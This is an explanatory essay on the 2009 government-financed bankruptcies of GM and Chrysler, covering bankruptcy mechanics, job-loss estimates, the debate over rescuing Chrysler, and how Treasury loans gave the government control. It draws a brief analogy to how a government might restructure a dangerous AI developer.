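# The 2009 GM and Chrysler rescues, and whether a dangerous AI firm would be restructured rather than shut down

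## What happened to GM and Chrysler, and what does a bankruptcy do?

In 2009 the United States government used public money to take General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, two of the country's three largest carmakers, through bankruptcy. Both firms had nearly run out of cash at the end of 2008, and President George W. Bush lent them enough to last the winter. Barack Obama's administration then rejected the recovery plans the firms had written in return for the loans, had GM's chief executive resign, and financed bankruptcies in which new companies bought the plants and brands worth keeping and left behind much of the old debt. Afterward the government owned 61 percent of GM and 10 percent of Chrysler, according to *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bailout money for Congress. The Treasury sold its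 last GM shares in December 2013.

If a government came to see a widely used AI developer as a serious threat to the public, would it be more likely to force new leaders, new owners or new ways of working on the firm, as the US government did at GM, than to close it? And would restructuring remove the danger?

### How a bankruptcy works

The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022) explains that US bankruptcy law has two conflicting aims: to give debtors a fresh start, and to get creditors as much of their money back as possible in an orderly way. Harlow Motors, a firm invented to show how this works, builds trucks in a modern plant and small cars in an old one, and has just run out of cash. Here is its balance sheet, in millions of dollars.

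| Harlow owns | | Harlow owes | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck plant and brand | 70 | Bank loan, secured on the truck plant | 40 |
| Old car plant | 10 | Bonds, unsecured | 60 |
| Cash | 0 | Retirees' health care, unsecured | 30 |
| Total | 80 | Total | 130 |

The bank is a secured creditor. If Harlow stops paying, the bank has a claim on one specific asset, the truck plant. The bondholders and the retirees are unsecured creditors, whose claims aren't backed by a particular asset, and they ordinarily get paid later. Shareholders come last, and since Harlow owes 50 more than it owns, their stock is worthless whatever happens next.

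Harlow's truck plant is worth 70 as a working business, but its presses, robots and land would bring in only 30 if sold separately. In a liquidation, which for most firms takes place under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, a trustee sells everything in roughly this way and shares out the proceeds. The company then "ceases to exist", in the words of the textbook chapter *Introduction to the Business Bankruptcy System*. The bank gets all 30 from the truck plant. It is still owed 10, which brings the unsecured claims to 100, and the 10 from the old car plant pays those claims ten cents on the dollar. The bank ends up with 31, the bondholders with 6 and the retirees with 3, and the workers lose their jobs.

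Under Chapter 11 the firm keeps operating while a court oversees the settlement of its debts. The filing triggers an "automatic stay", which stops creditors from seizing property or collecting on old debts. The managers usually remain in charge. According to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the federal judiciary's guide for the public, a trustee replaces them only in a small number of cases, for causes such as fraud or gross mismanagement. Harlow would then propose a reorganisation plan that sets out who gets what, and the creditors would vote on it class by class. A class accepts the plan if more than half of its creditors, holding at least two thirds of the money owed to the class, vote for it, so bondholders with slightly more than 20 of Harlow's 60 in bonds could make their class reject it. For the first 120 days only the firm may propose a plan. A judge can extend that period to as long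 as 18 months, and some cases go on for years.

Harlow has wages to pay on Friday. Few lenders would lend to a bankrupt firm if they had to wait for all its earlier lenders to be repaid first, so the law lets a judge give a new lender higher priority. This is called a debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan, and the firm normally repays it before its older debts. Suppose Harlow borrows 10 this way and spends it on wages and steel.

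The firm can then try a sale under Section 363 of the code, which is faster than a plan. A bankrupt firm can sell assets outside its ordinary business if the judge agrees, and the judge can agree before creditors vote on any plan. So a new company, formed to buy the assets, pays 70 for the truck plant and the brand and carries on making trucks. The old company keeps the debts and the car plant, which it sells for 10. The bank's claim on the truck plant becomes a claim on the money the new company paid for it. Out of the 80, the DIP lender takes back 10 and the bank takes 40. That leaves 30 for unsecured claims of 90, so each unsecured creditor gets a third of what it was owed, with 20 going to the bondholders and 10 to the retirees.

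Every creditor does better than in the liquidation, but only because somebody lent the 10 and somebody paid the 70. GM and Chrysler could not find a lender or a buyer. Goolsbee and Krueger (2015) write in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* that private money for the two bankruptcies "simply did not exist" in early 2009, and that any foreign buyer would have faced months of government review with a high chance of refusal. Both advised the Obama administration on the rescue, so they are defending a decision they took part in, although they had argued against saving Chrysler.

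### How the firms ran out of money

GM's books looked worse than Harlow's. When it filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, it listed $82 billion of assets and $173 billion of liabilities. *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry*, a briefing for Congress (Canis, Bickley and colleagues, 2009), breaks down the $23.8 billion that Chrysler owed in February 2009. Outside lenders held $6.9 billion of secured debt. Chrysler's majority owner, the private-equity firm Cerberus, and its minority owner, the German carmaker Daimler, held another $2 billion. The government's emergency loan was $4.3 billion. The largest item was $10.6 billion of unsecured debt for retired workers' health care.

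GM lost almost $40 billion in 2007 and another $31 billion in 2008. The 2007 loss was less alarming because, as Canis and colleagues point out, most of it came from a one-time write-down of tax credits that GM had expected to use in later years, which took no cash out of the business. In 2008, by contrast, GM's revenue from making cars fell from $179 billion to $148 billion. Chrysler lost $8 billion that year, and its cash shrank from $9.4 billion at mid-year to about $2.5 billion by December.

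A long decline led to these losses. GM, Ford and Chrysler together made 71 percent of the vehicles sold in the United States in 1998 and 47 percent in 2008. Goolsbee and Krueger argue that even these figures understate the fall in demand, because by 2008 the three firms were selling their cars for $2,000 to $3,000 less than comparable models from their rivals. Buyers doubted the quality of Detroit's cars, got less for them second-hand, and found few economical ones when fuel prices rose. GM's share fell the most over the long run, from half the market in 1962 to less than a fifth in 2009.

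Much of Detroit's spending did not fall when its car sales did. The three firms had promised pensions and health care, known as "legacy costs", to hundreds of thousands of retired workers. Their contracts with the United Auto Workers (UAW) union also gave laid-off workers 95 percent of their pay, so idling a plant saved little in wages. Meanwhile, Toyota, Honda and other foreign firms were expanding in mostly non-union plants in the American South. Detroit's hourly labour cost almost 25 percent more than theirs, and almost 45 percent more with the cost of retirees included.

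In 2007 and 2008 the UAW agreed with each of the three firms to move retirees' health care into a trust called a VEBA (voluntary employees' beneficiary association). The firms would put large sums of cash and notes into the trust at the start and then be free of the obligation. GM and Chrysler turned out not to have the cash this required.

Then sales collapsed. US buyers took 17.3 million cars and light trucks in 2000 but only 13.2 million in 2008, the lowest in 26 years. Sales bottomed out in 2009 at below 10 million a year, according to Goolsbee and Krueger. Petrol reached $4.11 a gallon in July 2008, which turned buyers away from the pickups and sport-utility vehicles that Detroit relied on for its profits. It had fallen to $1.74 by December, but by then credit had dried up. Nine in ten American buyers paid for their cars with a loan, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel, and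 the lending arms of GM and Chrysler were struggling to raise any money to lend.

The chief executives blamed the financial crisis. Robert Nardelli of Chrysler told Congress that the firms were asking for help "for one reason", the recession that the crisis had caused in their industry. Goolsbee and Krueger reject this, pointing out that foreign-owned plants in the United States were hiring while Detroit was shrinking. Sales figures for the first four months of 2009 partly support both views. Compared with a year earlier, sales of North American-built vehicles fell by 26 percent at Honda, 28 percent at Toyota and 32 percent at Nissan, so even well-run firms lost a quarter or more of their business. They fell by 35 percent at Ford, 49 percent at GM and 61 percent at Chrysler. Some of that gap probably reflects buyers' reluctance to own a car whose maker might soon disappear, but the record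 of the decade before 2008 suggests that most of the weakness predated the crisis.

Ford had the same union as GM and Chrysler and many of the same legacy costs, and it lost $14.6 billion in 2008. It never took an emergency loan because it had raised $23.5 billion in December 2006 by pledging nearly everything it owned. At the time, observers thought it the most likely of the three to fail. Long-run weakness put all three firms in danger, but GM and Chrysler needed rescuing in the autumn of 2008 because they lacked Ford's cash.

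### The request to Congress and the bridge loans

On 18 and 19 November 2008 the three chief executives appeared before committees of the Senate and the House of Representatives and asked for a $25 billion "bridge loan" to carry them until sales recovered. They wanted it without conditions. Democratic leaders in the Senate proposed to take the money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the fund Congress had created in October to rescue the financial system. The Bush administration objected and suggested using an Energy Department loan programme for fuel-efficient vehicles instead. On 21 November congressional leaders told the firms to come back with detailed plans.

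The firms did so on 2 December, and the total they requested had grown to $34 billion. GM asked for up to $18 billion and needed $4 billion of it by the end of the month. Chrysler wanted $7 billion by 31 December because it expected to spend $11.6 billion in the first quarter of 2009, the time of year when car sales are lowest. Ford asked only for a $9 billion credit line that it hoped not to use.

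On 10 December the House voted 237 to 170 for a smaller package of $14 billion in loans from the Energy Department programme, overseen by a presidential appointee whom the press called the "car czar". The appointee would have to call in the loans if the firms, the union and the lenders had not agreed on a restructuring by 31 March. Republican senators would not support the bill. A group of senators tried to add specific concessions from workers and bondholders but could not agree on them. On 11 December a motion to end debate won 52 votes to 35, short of the 60 needed, and the Senate dropped the bill.

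The next day, 19 December, the White House changed its position, and Bush announced that the loans would come from TARP. He said that leaving the firms to the market would almost certainly end in "disorderly bankruptcy and liquidation", which his staff estimated would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs. The TARP law authorized buying troubled assets from financial institutions, and the Congressional Oversight Panel reported considerable debate over whether it covered carmakers.

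GM got $13.4 billion in three instalments and Chrysler $4 billion at once, with further loans for their lending arms. In return, the Treasury became a secured creditor, with a first claim on everything the two firms had not already pledged and a junior claim on the rest. The firms had to sell their stakes in private aircraft and get government approval for certain executives' bonuses. Most importantly, they had to show that they could become "viable", meaning that the business had a positive value after all current and future costs and could repay the government in full.

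The loan terms also set targets. Each firm was to cut its debt by two thirds, pay half of what it owed the VEBA in shares instead of cash, and bring wages and work rules into line with those of its competitors. A presidential designee would judge whether each firm had done enough, and could call in the loan if it had not. The deadline for that judgment was 31 March 2009, with one possible extension of 30 days. Bush had set these terms without an act of Congress, so his successor could change them the same way.

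GM and Chrysler delivered their plans on 17 February 2009, four weeks after Obama took office. GM now wanted at least $22.5 billion in total, and perhaps $30 billion if the market stayed weak. It proposed to concentrate on four American brands: Chevrolet, Cadillac, Buick and GMC. It would also cut 47,000 jobs worldwide by the end of the year and reduce its US plants from 47 to 33 by 2012. Chrysler asked for $5 billion more from TARP and $6 billion from the Energy Department. It said it could continue alone, join with the Italian carmaker Fiat, or wind itself up in an orderly way. In a partnership, Fiat would take 35 percent of Chrysler and supply small-car technology and distribution abroad, but no cash.

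The main scenario in GM's plan had Americans buying 16.8 million vehicles in 2014, compared with 12.6 million in Chrysler's. Evercore, an investment bank hired by GM, found that GM would be worth between $5 billion and $14 billion if GM's forecast came true, excluding what it owed to the VEBA. It found that GM would be worth less than nothing if sales reached only 15.3 million, so GM would not be viable if Chrysler's forecast was right.

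### Timeline, November 2008 to December 2013

- 18–19 November 2008: GM, Ford and Chrysler ask Congress for $25 billion.
- 2 December 2008: The three firms submit plans and requests that total $34 billion.
- 10 December 2008: The House passes a $14 billion loan bill.
- 11 December 2008: The bill fails in the Senate.
- 19 December 2008: Bush announces $17.4 billion in TARP loans to GM and Chrysler.
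- 31 December 2008: GM draws its first $4 billion.
- 2 January 2009: Chrysler draws its $4 billion.
- 17 February 2009: GM and Chrysler deliver their viability plans.
- 30 March 2009: Obama rejects both plans, and GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, steps down at the government's request.
- 30 April 2009: Chrysler files for Chapter 11.
- 1 June 2009: GM files for Chapter 11.
- 10 June 2009: The new Chrysler completes its purchase of the old company's main assets.
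- 10 July 2009: The new GM does the same.
- November 2010: GM returns to the stock market, and the Treasury sells part of its stake.
- July 2011: The Treasury sells its remaining stake in Chrysler to Fiat.
- December 2013: The Treasury sells its last GM shares.

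## Why did the government not let the firms fail?

Obama's advisers had about five weeks to judge the plans that GM and Chrysler delivered on 17 February 2009. They soon agreed that GM had to survive but split almost evenly over Chrysler, and Obama made that decision himself on 26 March.

The auto task force, a group of senior officials, did most of the work with a Treasury staff drawn mostly from Wall Street. Steven Rattner, a financier, led the staff and reported to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and to Larry Summers, director of the White House National Economic Council. The economists Goolsbee and Krueger, who took part, had reasons to be wary of a rescue. They did not want to copy Japan, where the government had propped up failing companies for years. Carmaking needs a lot of capital for each worker, so the same money might have saved more jobs in another industry. Polling that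 Obama saw also suggested that large majorities opposed bailing out any firm.

The advisers supported a rescue because they thought the firms would otherwise be liquidated. Rattner (2009) writes in *Why We Had to Bail Out GM and Chrysler* that no private capital was available, so both firms would have gone bankrupt, run out of cash and closed. The closures would also have cost the government more in unemployment benefits and health care, and would have passed tens of billions of dollars in pension promises to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer that was already short of funds. Many experts also told the advisers that losing GM would frighten consumers into spending less, just as the government was trying to get them to spend more.

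### How many jobs were at stake?

The two highest forecasts came from organisations with ties to the industry or its union. The Center for Automotive Research published *The Impact on the U.S. Economy of a Major Contraction* on 4 November 2008. The carmakers' trade association was a major sponsor of the centre's economics group. The Economic Policy Institute, whose board included nine union executives, among them the president of the UAW, published *When giants fall* a month later. Zandi (2008), the chief economist of Moody's Economy.com, gave the Senate a forecast in *The State of the Domestic Auto Industry*. The Bush White House published one when it announced the loans in December. Jackson (2008) obtained another from David Wyss, the chief economist of the rating agency Standard & Poor's, for *Loss of Automaker Jobs?* on the fact-checking site FactCheck.org.

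| Forecaster | Jobs lost | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Policy Institute | Up to 3.3 million | GM, Ford, Chrysler and all foreign-owned US plants |
| Center for Automotive Research | 2.5 to 3.0 million | The same |
| Zandi | 2.5 million "at risk", hundreds of thousands laid off | GM, Ford and Chrysler |
| White House | About 1.1 million | The American carmakers, with layoffs at suppliers and dealers |
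| Goolsbee and Krueger | At least 500,000 to 1 million | GM and Chrysler |
| Wyss | About 500,000 | GM and Chrysler, while Ford carries on |
| Goolsbee and Krueger | About 300,000 | Chrysler alone |

GM, Ford and Chrysler employed about 239,000 people in the United States, and the whole vehicle and parts industry employed about 733,000. The centre's researchers reached their estimate of nearly 3 million lost jobs by assuming that all three firms would close, that their suppliers would then go bankrupt, and that Toyota, Honda and every other foreign carmaker would have to halt their American plants for lack of parts. The lost wages would then cost another 1.7 million jobs in the wider economy. The Economic Policy Institute made similar assumptions, and up to 2.1 million of the 3.3 million job losses it estimated depended on what autoworkers spent. *Big Three failure would raise job losses*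 (Babin, 2008) reports that Rick Wagoner, GM's chief executive, nevertheless told Congress that the industry's collapse would cost three million jobs.

In Zandi's model, each job lost in car assembly leads to the loss of about nine others, so he counted 250,000 Detroit jobs as 2.5 million jobs "at risk". He expected actual layoffs to be in the hundreds of thousands. The nine other jobs include almost one in car maintenance and repair, although mechanics would presumably have had more work if people had kept their old cars longer.

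Wyss told Jackson that even 500,000 might be too high, because "People will still drive cars" and Toyota would expand its American production. In *Bankruptcy of Detroit's Big Three Automobile Companies*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Campbell and Winfree argue that job losses as large as the centre estimated could not all come in one year, and that a slower decline would give laid-off workers time to find other jobs.

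Goolsbee and Krueger admit that the government's own figures for job losses and supplier failures often came from the industry's representatives, who had an incentive to exaggerate. They saw it as part of their job to correct for this, and pointed out, for example, that about half of the workers in the supply chain made replacement parts, which drivers would still buy. They also expected other firms to use some of the closed plants. After these corrections, they were still confident that the collapse of both carmakers would immediately eliminate at least 500,000 to 1 million jobs.

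The case for saving GM therefore did not depend on the three-million figure. Wyss, who had no part in the decision, estimated job losses at the bottom of Goolsbee and Krueger's range. Even those losses would have come on top of a net loss of about 700,000 jobs a month across the economy.

### How could one carmaker's failure stop the others?

Much of the gap between 500,000 and 3 million jobs depends on whether Ford and the foreign-owned plants could have kept running, which depended on their suppliers. Suppose one firm makes seats for Harlow Motors, the invented carmaker, and for two healthy rivals. When Harlow is liquidated, the seat maker loses its orders. It is also an unsecured creditor for the seats it has already delivered, so it recovers ten cents on the dollar. It still has to pay its workers and its bank. If it goes under, the two rivals have to stop their assembly lines until they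 find another seat maker. Meanwhile they stop ordering glass, tyres and steel, which puts those suppliers in trouble too.

Several conditions for this chain reaction existed in early 2009. Large suppliers such as Lear, American Axle and Visteon were in severe financial trouble, and hundreds of smaller ones were close to failing. Zywicki (2019), in *The Chrysler and General Motors Bankruptcies*, puts Chrysler's unsecured trade debt alone at about $5.3 billion. Carmakers also shared many suppliers. Of Chrysler's suppliers, 66 percent also supplied GM and 54 percent also supplied Ford. In earlier years, strikes or natural disasters that cut off only a few parts had disrupted production across the industry.

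The overlap figures come from a request for emergency aid that the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, the suppliers' trade body, sent to the Treasury in February 2009. They give the number of shared suppliers but not how much of each supplier's business was with Chrysler. That matters because a supplier could probably have survived losing 5 percent of its sales, but probably not 50 percent.

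Ford's behaviour is better evidence, because a firm seldom lobbies to keep its competitors in business. Ford stood to win customers if its rivals closed, and its chief executive told the Senate that it did not need a bridge loan in the near term. Yet Ford publicly supported aid to GM and Chrysler, arguing that their failure would endanger its own production. Zandi agreed that Ford would be at "significant risk of bankruptcy" if either failed. Ford did have some interest in a generous bill, since it was also asking Congress for a standby credit line.

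### Should Chrysler have been saved?

Goolsbee and Krueger thought that GM's failure could bring down the whole industry, but that Chrysler's probably would not because Chrysler was much smaller. They also doubted that the market had room for both firms, because they expected Americans to buy 15 to 15.5 million vehicles a year once the economy recovered and thought both firms could make money only if sales rose above 16 million. Daimler, in good times, and then Cerberus had already failed to turn Chrysler around, and Fiat offered little that looked more promising.

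Goolsbee led the argument against a rescue in the meetings in Summers's office. His main argument was that if Chrysler closed, most of the people who would have bought its trucks, minivans and Jeeps would buy from GM or Ford instead. Those firms would then need more workers and more parts, so the country would lose fewer jobs than Chrysler did. GM would also need less public money. Harry Wilson, a member of Rattner's staff, calculated that Chrysler's liquidation could add billions of dollars a year to GM's operating income in a normal market.

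Goolsbee and Krueger support this argument with sales figures for 2008. About 75 percent of Chrysler's sales were in six segments, mostly large vehicles, and GM and Ford made two thirds of the non-Chrysler vehicles sold in those segments. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last multiplies them as an illustration. This calculation assumes that every Chrysler buyer still wants the same type of vehicle and chooses among the remaining brands in the same proportions as everyone else.

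| Segment | Share of Chrysler's sales (%) | GM and Ford's share of non-Chrysler sales (%) | Buyers switching to GM or Ford, per 100 Chrysler buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size pickups | 22.2 | 87.4 | 19.4 |
| Minivans | 21.5 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| Compact cars | 12.3 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| Mid-size SUVs | 10.5 | 48.3 | 5.1 |
| Full-size SUVs | 9.6 | 77.6 | 7.4 |
| Full-size cars | 8.8 | 83.1 | 7.3 |
| Mid-size cars | 7.1 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
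| Compact SUVs | 3.3 | 42.0 | 1.4 |
| Mid-size pickups | 2.4 | 22.3 | 0.5 |
| Sports cars | 1.9 | 66.7 | 1.3 |

The last column adds up to about 50, so roughly half of Chrysler's buyers would go to GM or Ford. That is less than the two-thirds figure suggests, mainly because minivans made up over a fifth of Chrysler's sales and GM and Ford sold few of them. Many of the remaining buyers would still choose a vehicle made in America, since foreign firms built models such as the Toyota Sienna and the Honda Odyssey there.

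Goolsbee and Krueger thought Chrysler's liquidation would eliminate 300,000 jobs if none of its buyers switched to another domestic producer in the short run. The same illustration extends to jobs if we start from that figure and assume that each vehicle sold supports the same number of jobs, whoever makes it.

- 50 of every 100 buyers choose GM or Ford, which restores 150,000 jobs.
- Another 25 choose a foreign brand built in the United States, which restores 75,000. The figure of 25 is invented.
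- The last 25 choose imports, so 75,000 jobs are gone for good.

The job loss falls from 300,000 to 75,000 only after the other carmakers have hired people and their suppliers have caught up. If a third of the switching happened in the first year, 225,000 people would still be out of work at the end of that year.

In his speech *Reflections on the Auto Restructurings*, Rattner (2010) said that he, Geithner and Summers had sensed the substitution argument was "more right than wrong", and that in theory the correct decision could have been to let Chrysler go. They chose to save it because of the prospect of losing 300,000 jobs in the short term during the worst downturn since the Great Depression. Goolsbee and Krueger answered that the whole economy was losing more than twice that number every month. But they conceded that other firms might take a long time to pick up Chrysler's production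 and buy its better divisions, and that its closure could bring down suppliers that GM and Ford needed.

Summers put Chrysler to a vote of the advisers, and accounts of the vote differ. Goolsbee and Krueger recall that he asked whether Chrysler would still exist in five years if it merged with Fiat with the government's backing. Slightly more than half of the advisers, including both economists, said no. According to Taylor (2010), in *When Chrysler could have sold for $1*, an article about Rattner's memoir, Summers asked whether they would save Chrysler if it had a 50 percent chance of lasting five years. Four advisers said no and three said yes. Rattner hesitated and then voted yes, and Summers broke the tie in Chrysler's favour. Rattner put Chrysler's chance of surviving for just two years at 51 percent, according to International Business Times' *Obama team was divided on Chrysler rescue*.

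Obama took up the question on 26 March. He considered it for 20 minutes in the morning, decided it was too important to rush, and returned to it for another 45 minutes that evening. His advisers went through the polls and the effect on unemployment. Obama then gave Chrysler 30 days to reach an acceptable deal with Fiat.

Goolsbee and Krueger quote Rattner's judgement that the case for saving Chrysler rested "more on political and social reality" than on economics. Gene Sperling, an adviser from Michigan, had argued for standing by the industrial Midwest. The Detroit News (2009) quoted Rattner as writing that the advisers recognised the "severe economic and political consequences" of a shutdown there. The public might blame Obama for the lost jobs, and Michigan's unemployment fund might run out of money. Summers said it was better to invest $6 billion in Chrysler's survival than to spend several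 billion on its closure. That investment comes to $20,000 a job counting 300,000 jobs, or $80,000 counting only the 75,000 that stay lost in the illustration. Whether Chrysler was worth saving depended heavily on how quickly its buyers and workers would have moved elsewhere, and nobody could measure that beforehand. Chrysler survived the five years, which most of the advisers had not expected.

### Could private lenders have paid for an ordinary bankruptcy?

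Critics argue that the government did not have to choose between rescue and liquidation, because GM and Chrysler could have gone through an ordinary Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Zywicki, a law professor who makes this argument in most detail, distinguishes a firm in financial distress, which is worth more running than broken up, from one that has failed economically, whose workers and plants would be worth more elsewhere. He argues that GM was plainly only in distress, because it had skilled workers, specialised plants and equipment, and brands with loyal customers. In normal times, he says, it could have found a debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan to keep operating during bankruptcy. Airlines, hotels and department stores go through Chapter 11 and keep their customers.

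Zywicki concedes that credit markets were not working normally in early 2009, and he thinks this could have justified a limited role for the government. It might have made a short-term DIP loan, or guaranteed one from private lenders, and otherwise left the case to the judge and the usual rules. Mitt Romney, later the Republican candidate for president, proposed something similar at the time. He wanted the government to "provide guarantees for post-bankruptcy financing" and to assure buyers that their warranties were safe.

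Private lenders were very unlikely to finance the firms through bankruptcy without a government guarantee. Goolsbee and Krueger describe the choice in early 2009 as "government money or bust". Zywicki replies that there is little evidence for or against this except the "self-serving testimony" of Bush and Obama officials. But Zandi, who worked for neither administration, told the Senate in December 2008 that debtor-in-possession (DIP) loans, which fund a firm during bankruptcy, would be "all but impossible to get" and that nothing would persuade lenders to take the risk. He favoured aid to the carmakers, but he testified two weeks before Bush announced the government loans, so he was not defending a rescue that had already been made.

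Zandi's testimony also supports the idea of a guarantee. He recommended lending the carmakers the $34 billion they had asked for and, if their plans failed, sending them into a prearranged bankruptcy in which the government would provide or guarantee the DIP loans and could also guarantee the warranties. With that backing, he expected job losses of thousands a month instead of hundreds of thousands. A lender with a government guarantee loses much less if the borrower collapses, so the lack of private money in 2009 doesn't settle whether a guarantee would have worked.

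A guarantee would still have left two problems. The first was how long a bankruptcy could take. Delphi, a parts maker that GM had spun off in 1999, had been in Chapter 11 for more than three years. Rattner's staff feared that drivers would not buy a car from a bankrupt firm that might not be there to repair it, and the longer the case lasted, the more sales the firm would lose. GM used up $13 billion in the first three months of 2009. At that rate, a year in bankruptcy would have cost about $52 billion, roughly as much as the Treasury eventually put into GM.

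Guaranteeing loans of that size would also have left taxpayers with most of the risk and given lenders little reason to insist on deep cuts or new managers. Zywicki objects that the government went much further than protecting its money, using its position as lender to dictate business plans and reward its political allies. His objection to how the government used its control applies even if GM and Chrysler could not have survived without public money.

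Zywicki considers Chrysler a harder case than GM. He thinks it might have failed economically, and he considers DIP loans to such firms highly risky. A limited guarantee followed by an ordinary bankruptcy could therefore have ended with GM reorganised and Chrysler liquidated, which is close to what Goolsbee and Krueger had argued for inside the administration.

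## How did the government take control, and how did it use and give up that control?

The government lent money directly to GM and Chrysler instead of guaranteeing private loans, and this gave it control months before it owned any of their voting shares. In the spring of 2009, while it was still only a lender, it rejected both firms' plans, had GM's chief executive resign, and told Chrysler to reach a deal with Fiat or get no more public money. The firms complied because they would have run out of cash without more Treasury loans.

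### Control through the next loan

A lender's power depends partly on how it pays out the loan. Suppose Harlow Motors, the invented carmaker, spends $5 million more each month than it takes in. If a lender pays out $60 million on the first day, Harlow can run for a year, and its managers can ignore the lender's advice as long as they keep to the contract. If the lender pays out $5 million a month instead, it can set new conditions each month, and the managers have to agree or miss the next payroll.

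GM's loans were closer to the monthly kind. The $13.4 billion that Bush agreed to lend came in three instalments, and the Treasury paid the last on 17 February 2009, after he had left office. GM was using cash so fast that it needed money again by the time the government judged its plan. The Obama administration lent it another $2 billion on 22 April and $4 billion on 20 May, while the two sides were still working on a new plan. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Steven Rattner*, Rattner later said that both GM and Chrysler would have run out of money by the end of March.

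The loans carried conditions from the start. The Bush administration's *Financing Assistance to Facilitate the Restructuring of Auto Manufacturers* (2008) separated binding conditions from targets. The firms had to open their books, limit executives' pay and stop paying dividends until they had repaid the government. They also had to report any transaction over $100 million, which the government could block. The cuts to debt, wages and payments to the retiree health trust (VEBA) were only targets. A firm could miss one if it explained why and showed that it would become viable anyway. The binding conditions limited the money leaving the firms, and the targets left the next administration free to ask for more.

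*The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module A* (Nye 2022), a Yale case study, describes how closely the Treasury could watch the firms. Every week they had to forecast their cash for the next 13 weeks, and every two weeks they had to report on their finances and any major changes they were planning. If a firm filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the Treasury also had the exclusive right to turn its loan into a debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan and so move ahead of older lenders, which means that filing would not have freed either firm from the government.

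Ford's managers were under no such pressure. According to Nye, the Ford family worried that accepting TARP money would dilute its stake, and the company had enough cash to refuse. Ford did borrow about $5.9 billion from the Energy Department's programme for fuel-efficient vehicles, but the task force never judged its business plan or its chief executive. An AI developer with plenty of money could refuse government money as Ford did, so a government that wanted to restructure it would need some other source of power over it.

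### The decisions of 30 March 2009

Obama announced on 30 March that neither firm's plan was good enough. According to Nygaard's *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module B*, the Treasury objected that GM had assumed that its market share would slip only slightly, after decades of steep decline, and that it could sell its cars for closer to their sticker prices. GM had also cut too few brands, models and dealers and done too little about retiree costs. The Treasury thought GM would fail to bring in meaningful cash even in a normal market. It judged Chrysler too small to survive alone because Chrysler could not afford the new models and engines it needed.

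In *Obama Administration New Path to Viability for GM & Chrysler* (2009), the U.S. Treasury gave GM 60 days of working capital and Chrysler 30. Canis and colleagues give the deadlines as 1 June for GM and 30 April for Chrysler. Bush's terms had allowed only one 30-day extension, so the Treasury offered to amend the loans.

The firms faced different consequences if they missed their deadlines. If Chrysler found no partner, it would get no more public money. This threat was believable because about half of Obama's advisers had wanted to let Chrysler fail. But the administration promised to support GM throughout its restructuring, in or out of court.

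A lender usually has little power over a borrower it can't let fail. The administration got around this by promising to save GM's business without promising to save its managers, shareholders or bondholders. If they refused concessions, GM could go through bankruptcy, and the Treasury now said publicly that a "quick and surgical" bankruptcy might be the firm's best chance. GM had always argued against bankruptcy because it expected bankruptcy to drive away customers.

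Obama's announcement could also have driven customers away, so the administration offered the same day to back the warranties of new GM and Chrysler cars sold during the restructuring. It had recently set aside $5 billion to help the carmakers pay their suppliers. They used only $413 million, according to Goolsbee and Krueger, and the Treasury got all of that back.

### Removing GM's chief executive

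According to The Detroit News, GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, offered to resign during the Bush administration if that was necessary to get the emergency loans, and he repeated the offer to Rattner in mid-March. Rattner turned him down at first, but on 27 March, three days before Obama's announcement, he asked Wagoner to step aside. Wagoner agreed and supported the choice of his deputy, Fritz Henderson, as the new chief executive. Lincoln Daily News (2009) reports that Wagoner also asked whether the administration planned to fire the president of the UAW.

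Rattner (2009), in *Why we had to get rid of GM's CEO*, defended the decision to remove Wagoner. GM had burned through $21 billion in a year and another $13 billion in one quarter, and he thought no management team with that record could stay. He also complained that Wagoner's team blamed nearly all of GM's problems on the financial crisis, oil prices, the yen exchange rate and the union. The crisis hurt every carmaker, but GM's sales fell much more steeply than Toyota's or Ford's, so Rattner had grounds for holding the managers partly responsible. Obama was kinder in public, saying the change was "not meant as a condemnation of Mr. Wagoner" (White House, 2009).

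Wagoner formally resigned. The Treasury had no vote at GM in March, so it could not have dismissed him, but it could have withheld the next loan if he had refused to go. GM's directors could have resisted on his behalf, but Rattner called the board "utterly docile" in the face of disaster, according to ABC News' *Administration 'Shocked' By GM & Chrysler's Condition Last Spring*.

The change at the top was small at first, because Henderson had been GM's president under Wagoner, although Rattner found him more energetic and more open to change. Kent Kresa became interim chairman, but a few months later Rattner wanted to replace him with Edward Whitacre, a former chief executive of AT&T. According to *Rattner's memoir opens curtain on auto bailouts*, Rattner tried over dinner to persuade Kresa to step down, failed, and later told him that he was making the change anyway. Whitacre soon also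 replaced Henderson, whom the government had chosen as chief executive in March.

The Treasury announced in March that GM would aim to replace a majority of its board. Goolsbee and Krueger report that about half of the directors left and that GM dismissed or reassigned several top executives. When the new GM took over the business in July, the Treasury had the right to appoint all but two of the company's first directors. The VEBA chose one, and the Canadian government, which had also lent money, chose the other.

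The new Chrysler had nine directors. The Treasury chose four, Fiat chose three, and the VEBA and Canada chose one each. These numbers had little to do with ownership, since the VEBA owned more than half of Chrysler and the Treasury about a tenth. The owners' agreement also made the head of Fiat, Sergio Marchionne, chief executive.

### What the lenders, the union and Fiat had to give up

Chrysler had to meet six requirements within its 30 days.

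- It had to get rid of most of its secured debt and all of its unsecured debt and shares. Suppliers on normal credit terms were exempt, since the plants could not run without their parts.
- The union and Fiat had to give up more than the Bush loans had asked for.
- A detailed business plan had to show that Chrysler could repay the taxpayers.
- The restructured company could need no more than $6 billion in Treasury loans.
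- Dealers and customers had to have a reliable source of credit.
- Chrysler had to explain how it would carry all this out, and the Treasury suggested a fast bankruptcy.

*The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module C*, Nye's companion study of Chrysler, describes the Treasury as a mediator in these talks and sometimes the lead negotiator. The Treasury itself handled the hardest part, negotiating over the $6.9 billion that Chrysler owed its senior secured lenders. By 28 April, lenders holding 70 percent of this debt had agreed to take $2 billion for all of it, or 29 cents on the dollar. The other lenders refused, and Chrysler filed for bankruptcy two days later.

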